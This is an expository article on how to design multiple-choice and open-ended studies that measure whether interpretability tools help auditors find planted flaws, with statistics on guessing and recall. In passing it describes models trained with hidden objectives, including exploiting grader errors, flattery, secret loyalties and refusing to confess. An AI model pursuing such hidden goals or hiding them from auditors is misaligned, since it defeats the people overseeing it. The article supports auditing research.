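# Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Tests of Whether Interpretability Tools Help Auditors Find Flaws

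## Auditors, explanation tools and the flaws they look for

A model audit is an investigation of an AI model to find its flaws. A flaw may be an ordinary error, such as an image classifier's tendency to mislabel certain photographs, or unintended behavior that the model's answers do not reveal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an "alignment audit" as a systematic investigation into whether a model pursues a hidden objective. The auditor can be a person, a team, or another AI model working as an agent, which prompts the audited model and reads its responses. Developers now audit models as part of preparing a release. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason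 about a grader although nothing in the prompt mentioned grading.

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can find a flaw just by reading those numbers, so researchers have built explanation tools, which are any methods that show something about why a model behaves as it does. Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test whether these tools help auditors find flaws. In multiple-choice tests, the auditor picks the real flaw from a list of candidates. In open-ended tests, the auditor has to identify the flaw without a list, as in a real audit. A tool could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

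### What explanation tools show

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to label photographs that contain a fork as cicadas.

A heat map colors each region of an image according to how much that region influenced the classifier's output. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dinner table "cicada" because of a fork, a good heat map would highlight the fork. But the auditor first needs a photograph with a fork in it, and someone who has that photograph and its wrong label has already completed much of the search for the flaw.

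A program can synthesize an image without such a photograph by altering an image step by step so that the classifier's output moves towards "cicada". The auditor then looks at the result, which should show something with prongs if the method works well. People often find these images hard to describe, as Casper and colleagues note, so two auditors may see different objects in the same picture.

Auditing language models requires other tools, most of which read activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels what they have in common. In its study of hidden objectives, Anthropic trained a model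 to exploit supposed errors in the system that graded its answers, one of which was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. While the model was adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, the active features included some about cooking, as expected, and others about the grading system's biases.

The newest tools describe activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to turn an activation into a short English description and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Well before any Russian appeared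 in the reply, the descriptions included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Following that clue, the researchers checked the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies that had not been translated.

### Why the tools need testing on users

All of these outputs can look convincing and still mislead. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, not to explain them, so a feature's label is a guess that someone adds afterwards. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness, and their fluent output makes them more persuasive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction proves only that the text carries enough information to identify the activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does. Some descriptions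 are false even about the prompt. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit says it contains the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the rhyme.

Even an accurate description does not help an auditor who overlooks it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when AI agents were the auditors. Some tools produced output that looked informative when the researchers judged it on its own but did not improve the agents' results. Some agents hardly used the tool, some could not separate useful evidence from noise, and others had the evidence but never formed a hypothesis from it.

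The call for tests with users is older than any of these language-model tools. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers were largely judging explanations by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They asked for evidence and sorted the possible tests by how close each comes to the real job. In an application-grounded test, people who do the actual work use the tool, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded test is cheaper and has lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally grounded test involves no people and scores the explanation with a formula. They consider this kind of test most appropriate once human studies have validated the class of model or explanation that the formula favors. The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder is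 one such formula.

A multiple-choice study with lay participants is a human-grounded test, so it simplifies the real task but is supposed to keep its "essence". Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the problem of which parts of the real task a simplified one has to keep. If coming up with the flaw is an essential part of auditing, then a test that lists the flaw among its options leaves that part out.

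### Planted flaws, control groups and uplift

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so researchers can't be sure whether an auditor's report is right, partly right or wrong, or whether an auditor who reports nothing has missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on planted flaws, which they train into a model on purpose so that they can check the auditor's answer. The fork that turns into a cicada is one example. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess when asked. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents such a game as a stress test of the assumption that existing audit techniques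 can detect misalignment.

A score on a planted flaw means little by itself. Auditors may find an easy flaw with no tool, just by chatting with the model. So a study also needs a control group: comparable auditors who face the same flaws under the same conditions but do not get the tool. The quantity of interest is the uplift,

uplift = (score with the tool) − (score of comparable auditors without it).

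Two results show why the subtraction matters. In an auditing game with a hidden motivation, Anthropic found that AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder, and no access to the training data behind the flaw, succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools, so the uplift was at least nine percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found a negative uplift. An agent that could only chat with the model named the planted behavior within ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. When the agent could also use a tool that shifts the model's activations toward honesty, it succeeded in 22.3% of runs, about 13 points lower. Without the chat-only control group, a reader might conclude that the tool uncovers about a fifth of hidden behaviors.

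What the control group gets in place of the tool also affects the result. After one team in its auditing game had used a sparse autoencoder to dig up the revealing training documents, Anthropic found that an ordinary search by meaning, with the same query, surfaced such documents equally well. Against auditors with a search engine, the autoencoder would have shown little uplift on that step. (It did keep an advantage in the omelette case, where a search for the recipe turned up only more recipes.)

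### Known and unknown flaws

In a study with a planted flaw, the researchers know what the flaw is and the auditor does not. The researchers can put it on a list of options, hint at its category in the instructions, or pick a tool that happens to suit it. Audits are meant to find unknown flaws, which are flaws that neither the auditor nor anyone advising the auditor can name beforehand. Nobody can tailor the options, instructions or tools to a flaw of this kind.

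Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, add that training a language model narrowly on one quirk often leaves traces of it in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated, and an auditor can spot the concept that doesn't belong. A natural flaw usually has its cause in the prompt itself, where nothing looks out of place. They took three kinds of activation-reading tool that had produced uplift in auditing games and tested them on behavior that nobody had planted. The task was to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior, and none of the tools produced any uplift over reading the transcript.

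That evidence is about predicting the effect of a stated change. There is little direct evidence about how the tools would do in a search for unknown flaws. In 2023, Casper and colleagues could cite comparatively few cases in which interpretability tools had identified previously unknown bugs. Three years later, Karvonen and colleagues still described the paper with the Russian replies as one of the few public cases in which such tools had generated hypotheses for debugging a model.

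### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Psychologists who study memory have long distinguished recognition, which is picking out the right answer when it is in view, from recall, which is producing it from memory. Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015), in *The Apple of the mind's eye*, asked 85 students to draw the Apple logo from memory, and one drew it without error. The students then saw eight versions of the logo, which differed in the direction of the leaf, the side of the bite and the shape of the bottom, and 47% chose the right one, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

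The two figures are not strictly comparable. A perfect drawing had to satisfy 14 criteria, while the choice depended on three features, and a student who drew the leaf slightly wrong still knew a good deal about the logo. This difference between the tasks makes the gap instructive, because the eight pictures already supplied most of the details that students had to recall when drawing. Blake and colleagues add that recognition might have been much better if the wrong options had been other companies' logos, so the 47% depends partly on the seven alternatives.

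Guessing also helps more on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended ones. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested former students of a psychology course and a comparison group who had never taken it. The comparison group did not reliably beat chance on any test, and chance on the recall tests turned out to be zero.

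The distinction between recognition and recall also applies to auditing, even though the auditor has never seen the flaw and must infer it. Suppose a synthesized image shows some thin grey prongs. An auditor given the options "fork", "apple", "sandwich" and "donut" can match the prongs to "fork". Without a list, the auditor might think of a comb, a rake, a fence or an insect's legs, or nothing at all. The tool may therefore help people pick "fork" from a list without ever leading anyone to think of forks unprompted.

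A control group does not remove this problem. Both groups see the same list, so subtracting the control group's score removes the effect of the list alone, but not the combined effect of the list and the tool. An auditor needs three bits of information to single out one of eight equally likely options (2³ = 8), and about ten to single out one of a thousand everyday objects. A tool that provides three bits could therefore produce a perfect score on the eight-option question, but leave an auditor without the list with about 125 candidates. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations partly because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, yet a multiple-choice test starts from such a list.

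Karvonen and colleagues question whether producing the hypothesis is the hard part. They took four behaviors that researchers had explained with a natural language autoencoder, including the Russian replies, and described each to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. Each model listed five possible causes, ten times per behavior. For every behavior and both models, the cause that the tool had helped to find was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten lists. Karvonen and colleagues infer that a strong model can usually think of the right explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, and that telling the right explanation from the wrong ones is an important skill to improve. They also observe that auditors often start with a suspicion, for example that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and then use the tool to check it. A test that states the candidate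 explanations resembles that kind of work reasonably well.

I would not put much weight on four cases, especially when the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

The argument also depends on having a symptom to explain. Someone had already noticed the Russian replies, and the open question was where they came from. Karvonen and colleagues set aside cases where an auditor scans many transcripts for anything strange, or receives a model with a planted quirk and no description of it. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw often has no odd behavior to describe yet.

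## Choosing the question format

The wording of a test question determines how much of the search the auditor has to do. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. A researcher could use this one flaw to test different skills by asking an auditor whether forks cause the error, which of eight objects causes it, or whether anything is wrong with the classifier at all.

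*Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning* (Scalise and Gifford, 2006) arranges 28 types of exam question on a scale of seven categories, from those where the student selects an answer to those where the student constructs one. Unlike students, who can assume that an exam question has an answer, auditors may not know whether there is anything to find, so the designer of an audit study also has to decide what to tell them beforehand.

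A cue is anything in the task that narrows the search. For the fork flaw, the important cues are that a flaw exists, how many flaws there are, which of the classifier's 1,000 labels goes wrong, and the words used in the answer. Recognition formats, such as multiple choice, supply those words by listing the candidate answers.

### Judging a stated claim

"Adding a fork to a photograph makes this classifier answer 'cicada' at least 20 percentage points more often. True or false?"

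This question gives the auditor the object, the label and the wording, so the auditor only has to check a finished hypothesis against the tool's output. It does not reveal whether the flaw exists, as long as some of the claims in the test are false.

The claim needs to include a number because the planted flaw worked on only 30.8% of test pictures, so it is strictly false that the classifier labels any picture with a fork as a cicada. Karvonen and colleagues used a template for their claims about language models. Each claim states a behavior, how often it occurs and a change to the prompt, and predicts that the change will shift the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true only if the measured shift was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The fork flaw falls between those limits, so their rule would exclude it from the test.

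False claims also have to be plausible. Karvonen and colleagues used causes that an AI investigator had thought worth testing but that experiments then ruled out. For the classifier, a suitable false claim might name a knife, once someone had checked that knives do not make it predict "cicada".

After those experiments, a program can grade any number of auditors. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1.90 in model fees for each behavior they investigated, and each behavior yielded up to four claims. They had 1,294 usable claims for one audited model, enough to measure the lack of uplift precisely. Across the tools and settings they tried on that model, giving an AI auditor a tool changed its chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one by only −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points. Few open-ended studies could afford a comparison that large.

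The format suits audits that start from a suspicion. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers used explanation tools to check whether a model had recognized a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedged in its reports on the models about how far to trust the tools, because nobody knew the right answers. If the tools did well on similar claims that an experiment can settle, auditors would have some reason to trust them.

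### Choosing between two answers or among eight

"Which of these makes the classifier answer 'cicada': the fork or the plate beside it?"

The auditor now knows that the flaw exists, which label it affects and that one of two objects is responsible. The auditor only has to decide between two explanations. This is a forced choice, so the auditor must pick one even if only by guessing. Guesses are right half the time, so the researcher needs many such questions to see a difference between tools. Each question is easy to write, and a program can grade it.

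Engineers face choices like this. Casper and colleagues searched for images that make a network mistake one breed of dog for another. The images had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these features mattered. A two-option question suits a tool meant to settle such cases. The two options must be ones a real auditor might confuse, since an auditor could tell a fork from an elephant with almost any tool.

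In their eight-option test, Casper and colleagues showed participants ten synthesized images and asked which option the images resembled. For this flaw, the options were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. Participants could answer without knowing that the images were related to cicadas or a faulty classifier. The researchers had already run the tool on the right label, produced 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own measure, so the test measured only how well participants could interpret the images.

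The multiple-choice format made a large experiment possible because nobody had to interpret the answers. In the experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about 12 flaws, with 100 people assigned to each of nine tools and another 100 to all nine together. With 100 answers, the standard error of a score is at most 5 percentage points. Scores on the fork question ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the tool, far too wide a spread to be noise.

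Casper and colleagues warn that multiple choice can make a failed tool look successful. People who see a meaningless image and have to choose an answer may lean toward the right one by coincidence. They can also lean away from it, as with the 1% score, which is well below the 12.5% expected from random choice.

Few real decisions have exactly eight possible answers. *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs* makes this criticism of medical exams and argues that the number of options should match what clinicians face in practice. By that standard, an audit against a register of twelve known risks should offer those twelve options plus "none of these", and a question about what the classifier mistakes for a cicada should offer hundreds.

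### Choosing from a list of hundreds

"Which object makes the classifier answer 'cicada'? Start typing, then pick your answer from the list."

Medical schools call this a long-menu question. The list stays hidden until the student types a few letters, so a student who doesn't know the answer can't browse it for ideas. The auditor therefore has to think of a fork, but still learns that the flaw exists, which label it affects and that the answer is one everyday object. The list also fixes the level of description, which rules out answers like "something shiny" or "tableware".

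*Comparison between Long-Menu and Open-Ended Questions in computerized medical assessments* (Rotthoff, Baehring and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomized trial with 142 medical students that compared choosing from a list of more than 500 terms with writing free answers to the same nine questions. Students got 73.3% right with the list and 73.5% without it, and took about the same time per question (101 and 107 seconds). For answers of this kind, a long list seems to be a good substitute for a blank box, and a program can grade the responses.

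A short list is a poorer substitute. In *Comparison of long-menu and single-best-answer multiple choice questions*, Cerutti, Stollar and colleagues (2019) gave students 88 exam questions in two versions, one with a long menu of answers and one with usually five options. Students answered 71.45% correctly with the long menu and 77.80% with the short list. Of the wrong answers they picked from the long menu, 54.4% were missing from the short list. In the fork example, those would be the combs and rakes that an eight-option question leaves out. But the two versions separated strong students from weak ones about equally well, so a researcher who only wants to rank auditors may gain little from the longer list.

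Long menus take more work to prepare, although one list can serve every question in a test. Test takers also need some practice using them. Rotthoff and colleagues gave students who used a long menu an extra text box, and in 20 of 630 cases a student picked a wrong term from the list but typed the right one in the box. Most of these wrong picks were so implausible that they looked like slips.

A more serious restriction is that the answer must be a short term with few synonyms, such as "fork". The hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game was to exploit supposed errors in a grading system. Describing that objective would take a sentence, which no alphabetical list could match. The real task closest to this format is probably filing a bug report in a system with fixed categories.

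### Free answers when the auditor knows the affected class

"Some object makes this classifier answer 'cicada' when it shouldn't. What is it?"

Without a list of answers, the auditor still knows that there is one flaw, where it is and that an object causes it. But the auditor has to interpret the evidence, name the object and decide when the name is good enough. An engineer has to do the same after users complain about a flaw, such as unexpected cicadas.

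*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on the same network. Besides its 12 published flaws, the network had four secret ones. Entrants knew the affected labels (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag) but not the objects that triggered them, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams made four guesses each and got 15 of the 20 right.

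Wrong guesses in an open-ended test can help explain why a team missed a flaw. One team answered "boxing gloves" for the punching bag and "barrel" for the drum. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum, so the team had probably found ordinary associations instead of the planted ones. In an eight-option test, researchers would see this mistake only if they had thought to list it.

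Participants in the earlier eight-option survey were crowdworkers looking at ten pictures, while the competition teams could use any means they liked, and four of the five had developed their own methods. The competition score of 15 out of 20 therefore doesn't show that free answers are easier, even though it is higher than the 49% average that survey participants reached with the best set of images.

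Both teams that found all four objects compared the faulty network with a clean one, which auditors might not have in practice. If a flaw arose in ordinary training, there is no clean copy to compare against. One of the teams asked a language model for words related to each label, measured how strongly each word's concept affected both networks, and looked for concepts that affected only the faulty one. This method turns the open-ended question back into a choice from a long list, except that a program writes the list.

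Someone has to grade the answers to an open-ended test. The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant, which seems fair, but a multiple-choice test avoids such judgment calls. Expert teams are also scarce, and twenty guesses are too few to distinguish good tools from slightly better ones.

### Free answers when the auditor knows only that a flaw exists

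"Someone has planted a flaw in this classifier. Find it."

The search is much larger when the auditor does not know the label. The image-synthesis tools in the competition start from a label and generate images that make the classifier choose it, so the auditor would have to run such a tool on all 1,000 labels. At ten images per label, that makes 10,000 images, nearly all of them showing features the classifier has learned correctly. The developers of one competition tool found that these ordinary features tended to obscure the planted ones, and they warn that the tool may be hard to use for large-scale searches.

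This format therefore tests whether auditors can decide where to look and notice something odd. They still benefit from knowing that giving up is always a mistake. If they also know there is only one flaw, they can stop as soon as they find it. A company is in a similar position when it learns that someone has tampered with its training data but not what the tampering did.

Such studies are hard to run with human auditors because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, suitable people have to be available and nobody can repeat the game after learning the answer. In Anthropic's game, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This shows that the task is possible but gives only a rough estimate of how often auditors would succeed, since the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. AI agents can start again without any memory of the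 answer, which makes the game much easier to repeat.

### Free answers when the model may be sound

"Examine this classifier. Report any flaws you find, or report that you found none."

In an open-ended test with no hints, the auditor isn't told whether the model has a flaw, where it might be, what vocabulary describes it, or how many flaws there are. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, so the researcher can count false alarms, which are reports of flaws the model does not have. Auditors must decide how much evidence justifies a report and when to stop looking. A developer has to make the same decisions before releasing a model, so this format comes closest to a search for unknown flaws.

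It is also the hardest to run, partly because a sound model is difficult to find. Casper and colleagues searched a standard classifier for mistakes that nobody had planted. They found that pictures of cats could make it label envelopes as cartons, and that pictures of small children could make it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. They tried 5,000 pairs of labels that the classifier easily confuses, and for all but one pair they found a natural image that caused the intended mistake at least once.

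An auditor who receives the "sound" classifier and reports the cats would be right, but a grader who only checks for planted flaws would record a false alarm. The researcher therefore has to test every reported flaw on the model. Auditors also spend part of their time on models with no planted flaw, which leaves fewer attempts at finding flaws the researcher already knows about.

### When a recognition format is the better choice

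An open-ended test is not necessarily more valid than a multiple-choice one. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analyzed American college-level exams in chemistry and history that contained both kinds of question. The open-ended answers added little information beyond the multiple-choice answers. If the same were true of audits, collecting open-ended answers would waste resources.

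The exam results may not apply to tool studies, because the exams rank students by what they know, whereas a tool study compares groups. A tool that helps a whole group pick the flaw from a list may not help anyone name the flaw without one. The exam results are therefore a good reason to use multiple choice to rank auditors, but a weaker reason to use it to judge tools.

Some audits, though, only require recognizing flaws that have already been described. A developer who checks every new model for flattery, secret loyalties and other listed risks is judging stated claims, and an open-ended test would measure a skill that this job hardly uses. Recognition formats also suit the early development of a tool, when researchers want to compare many versions quickly. Researchers should test these versions on several flaws. One image generator scored 1% on the fork question but 96% on a similar question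 about an apple and 100% on one about a sandwich. A researcher who had tested it only on forks would have discarded it, but a modified version later set the competition's record on the eight-option survey and found all four secret objects.

A researcher can also use two formats in sequence, as long as the free answer comes first. Rotthoff and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students answered each question freely and then again with a long menu. The same order would work for the fork. Auditors who wrote "comb" and then chose "fork" from a list would show they could recognize the flaw but not name it.

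| Purpose of the study | Suitable format | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a tool helps auditors check a suspicion or a list of known risks | True-or-false judgments of stated claims, many of them false | Auditors never have to think of a hypothesis |
| Test whether a tool can separate two likely causes | Choice between two answers | Guesses are right half the time |
| Compare many versions of a tool quickly | Choice among eight, across several flaws | Scores depend on the wrong options |
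| Test whether auditors can name a flaw, with automatic grading | Choice from a list of hundreds | Answers must be short, fixed terms |
| Test whether a tool helps trace a known symptom to its cause | Free answer, affected class known | Someone must judge the answers |
| Find out whether a tool helps auditors recognize a flaw but not name it | Free answer first, then a choice among eight | Each auditor can answer only once per flaw |
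| Test a search for suspected tampering | Free answer, only the existence of a flaw known | Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat the search |
| Estimate how a tool would perform in an audit before release | Free answer, model may be sound | Researchers must check every reported flaw on the model |

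## How answer options change the score

When auditors pick a planted flaw from a list, part of their score comes from the tool and part from the list. Participants in Casper and colleagues' survey, choosing among eight objects, got 49% right with the best set of images. One standard formula estimates that they would have gotten 42% right if choosing among a thousand objects, and another estimates about 3%. The formulas disagree because they make different assumptions about what people do when they are unsure.

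### Lucky guesses

Suppose a share k of the auditors know the answer and everyone else picks evenly among the m options. The expected share of correct answers, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

For a score of 49% on eight options, k = (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 0.42. Under this model, about 42% of people knew the answer and another 7% guessed correctly.

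Examiners have long used the same correction in another form. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices. With eight choices, blind guessing should produce one right answer for every seven wrong ones, so the formula subtracts one point for every seven wrong answers. For 49 right and 51 wrong, the corrected score is 49 − 51/7, again about 42.

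The correction for guessing changes the size of each uplift but not the ranking of the tools. It subtracts the same constant from both groups' scores and then rescales them, which multiplies every uplift by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of answer options. An uplift of 10 points becomes about 11 with eight options and 20 with two. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) found the equivalent for exams in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*. They simulated students who answered every question and scored them under three rules with different penalties for wrong answers. When they adjusted the pass mark to each rule, the same students passed under all three.

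The bigger problem is that the correction assumes people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options, which *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) called "usually totally implausible". Most people who are unsure know something. Suppose that every participant could rule out six of the eight objects and guessed at random between the other two, a fork and a faucet. They would score 50% on average, and the corrected score would imply that 43% of them knew the answer, when nobody did.

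People also don't spread their guesses evenly across the answer options. With one tool's images, only 1% of people answered the fork question correctly. The correction for guessing turns that into −13%, which is impossible for a share of people.

Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, estimated how much students guess blindly on a medical exam. If blind guessers choose evenly among the options, the share of students who guess correctly by luck can be no larger than the share who choose the least popular wrong option. On average, 1% of students chose that option. Students scored 15 points higher with options than without, so blind luck can explain only about one of those points.

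People also recognize answers they could not have produced, as Frary points out, and no theory predicts how often. Estimating what the same people would have scored on open-ended questions therefore requires an experiment with both formats, not just a corrected multiple-choice score.

### How much of the search the list does

Bits of information, each of which halves the number of candidates, offer a way to measure the help that a list gives. Singling out one object takes about 10 bits among 1,000 equally likely candidates but only 3 among eight, so the list itself has supplied

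log₂(1000/8) = log₂(125) ≈ 7 bits.

Suppose a tool's images show that the object is a small metal utensil, which narrows the thousand candidates to twenty. Without a list of options, an auditor who picks one of the twenty is right 5% of the time. If the auditor instead chooses from a list containing the correct answer, a fork, and seven objects drawn at random from the other 999, the auditor is right about 94% of the time, because usually none of the seven is a small metal utensil.

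Candidates are seldom equally likely, so which wrong options are listed can matter more than how many there are. Suppose that before looking at any images, an auditor gives a fork a 1 in 50 chance of being the answer and each of the seven distractors a 1 in 5,000 chance. Reading the list raises the fork's chance to 93%, because the odds in its favor are now 100 to 7. If each distractor had started out as likely as the fork, the fork's chance would be one in eight.

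The figure of 1,000 candidates is an assumption. If the auditor also has to find which of the classifier's 1,000 labels goes wrong, there are a million pairs of object and label. A question that names the label and lists eight objects then supplies 17 of the 20 bits needed to identify the right pair. For a language model with a hidden objective, nobody can count the candidates, so the calculation shows only that a short list supplies most of the information needed to find the objective.

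### Weak evidence and long lists

Real tool output is vaguer than in the cases so far, where the tool either ruled an object out or left it in. An image may look somewhat like a fork, a little like a faucet and hardly at all like a car. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, deals with this kind of evidence.

We can model the auditor as giving each option a number for how well it fits the images. The numbers for wrong options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numbers for the true flaw follow the same curve, shifted up by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). d′ measures how far the tool makes the true flaw stand out, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a useless tool.

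The auditor picks the option with the highest number. Suppose the true flaw gets the number x. Any one wrong option falls below x with probability Φ(x), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. All m − 1 wrong options fall below it with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulated this formula for up to 1,000 options. Knoblauch, in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, documents a function in the statistics language R that converts a score into d′ for any number of options. A few values show how much the number of options matters:

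| d′ | 2 options | 8 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 71% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% | 41% |

Given the same evidence, an auditor with a d′ of 1 looks competent on a two-option test but nearly helpless on a thousand-option test.

Uplift also depends on the number of options. Improving a tool from a d′ of 1 to a d′ of 2 adds 32 points with eight options but only 10 with a thousand. Improving it from 2 to 3 adds 21 points with eight options and 29 with a thousand. If the real task is more like choosing from a thousand options, an eight-option test overstates the gain from the first improvement and understates the gain from the second.

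A score of 49% with eight options corresponds to a d′ of 1.31, which predicts a score of about 3% with a thousand options. The guessing correction predicts 42%. Researchers could test which prediction is more accurate by asking the same question with 32 options. The score should fall to 44% if people either know the answer or guess, and to 25% if they weigh noisy evidence as signal detection theory describes.

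Medical students' scores are much closer to the guessing model. Cerutti and colleagues' students scored 77.8% on short lists, usually of five options, and 71.45% with a long menu. Correcting the short-list score for guessing gives 72%, almost exactly the long-menu score. The signal detection formula predicts a fall to about 21% with 256 options.

The formula is probably off because it assumes that the numbers for the options are independent and that every wrong option is an equally strong competitor. A student with a patient in mind can quickly rule out most of a long list. An auditor looking at prongs can also rule out most of a thousand objects, so 3% is probably too low. But 42% looks too high, because exam students have mostly either learned the answer or not, while auditors have to interpret a blurry picture in which combs and rakes remain plausible alternatives to a fork.

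### Thinking of the flaw and confirming it

Both formulas describe someone who compares evidence with candidates. An auditor with no list has to come up with the candidates first, so a discovery takes two steps. Let g be the chance that the auditor thinks of the true flaw, and c the chance that the auditor confirms it after thinking of it. Then

chance of discovery = g × c

while a recognition question, which puts the true flaw in front of everyone, measures roughly c.

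A tool may help auditors think of a flaw or confirm it. A heat map helps mainly with confirming, since it has to be run on a photograph with a fork. For example, it might raise the chance of confirming the flaw from 50% to 90%, while only 10% of auditors think of the flaw unprompted. The uplift would then be 40 points in a recognition test, which names the flaw, but only 4 points in a real audit, where discoveries would rise from 5% to 9%.

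A different tool might produce images that make auditors think of forks. Suppose it raises the share of auditors who think of the flaw from 20% to 60%, and that auditors who think of it confirm it 90% of the time, with or without the tool. A recognition test would show no uplift, even though the share of auditors who discover the flaw rises from 18% to 54%.

| | Think of the flaw | Confirm it | Score when the flaw is listed | Discoveries with no list |
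|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the heat map | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| With the heat map | 10% | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Without the suggestive images | 20% | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| With the suggestive images | 60% | 90% | 90% | 54% |

A researcher who had only the recognition scores would fund the heat map and drop the images. A tool can even improve recognition while reducing discoveries. Suppose it raises the share of auditors who confirm the flaw once they think of it from 50% to 80%, but distracts them so that only 20% think of it instead of 40%. Recognition then improves by 30 points, and discoveries fall from 20% to 16%.

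Answer options generally raise scores, but they can exaggerate or hide a tool's uplift. When a tool helps only with confirmation, the true gain is the gain on the recognition test multiplied by g, the share of auditors who think of the flaw. The test therefore exaggerates the gain greatly if few auditors think of the flaw and only slightly if most do. If g is 60%, the heat map would raise discoveries from 30% to 54%, a gain of 24 points. The Claude models in Karvonen and colleagues' guessing test at least matched that 60% rate.

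Forming a hypothesis can also be difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues saw AI agents that had useful evidence but never formed a hypothesis from it. Those agents might have done well with a list of possible answers.

The model leaves out three effects that matter when someone applies it to real scores. First, auditors who fail to confirm the flaw can still pick it by luck, which reduces the heat map's recognition uplift from 40 points to 35 on an eight-option test. Second, an auditor with a list can compare the options, and may choose "fork" as the most plausible of eight without being nearly sure enough to report it. Third, an auditor without a list may spend time testing wrong ideas and run out before reaching the right one.

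### Medical exams with and without options

Medical schools have many times set the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. A student reads about a patient and then either chooses from a short list of answers or types a few words. The difference matters to teachers because doctors have to diagnose patients without a list of options.

In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) gave 266 students 15 questions, first with a blank box and then with options. Students could not go back to change their typed answers. On every question, more students answered correctly with options.

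One question described a patient with a suspected diabetic emergency. Only 42 students typed that they would test for ketones, and another 165 chose that test when they saw it on the list. Blind guessing from five options would have given about 45 extra correct answers. Under the two-step model, about 20% of the students who could recognize the right test had thought of it themselves (42 out of 207). On a question about a blood film, which the same students answered on the same day, 141 typed the right answer and another 113 recognized it, so the figure was 56%.

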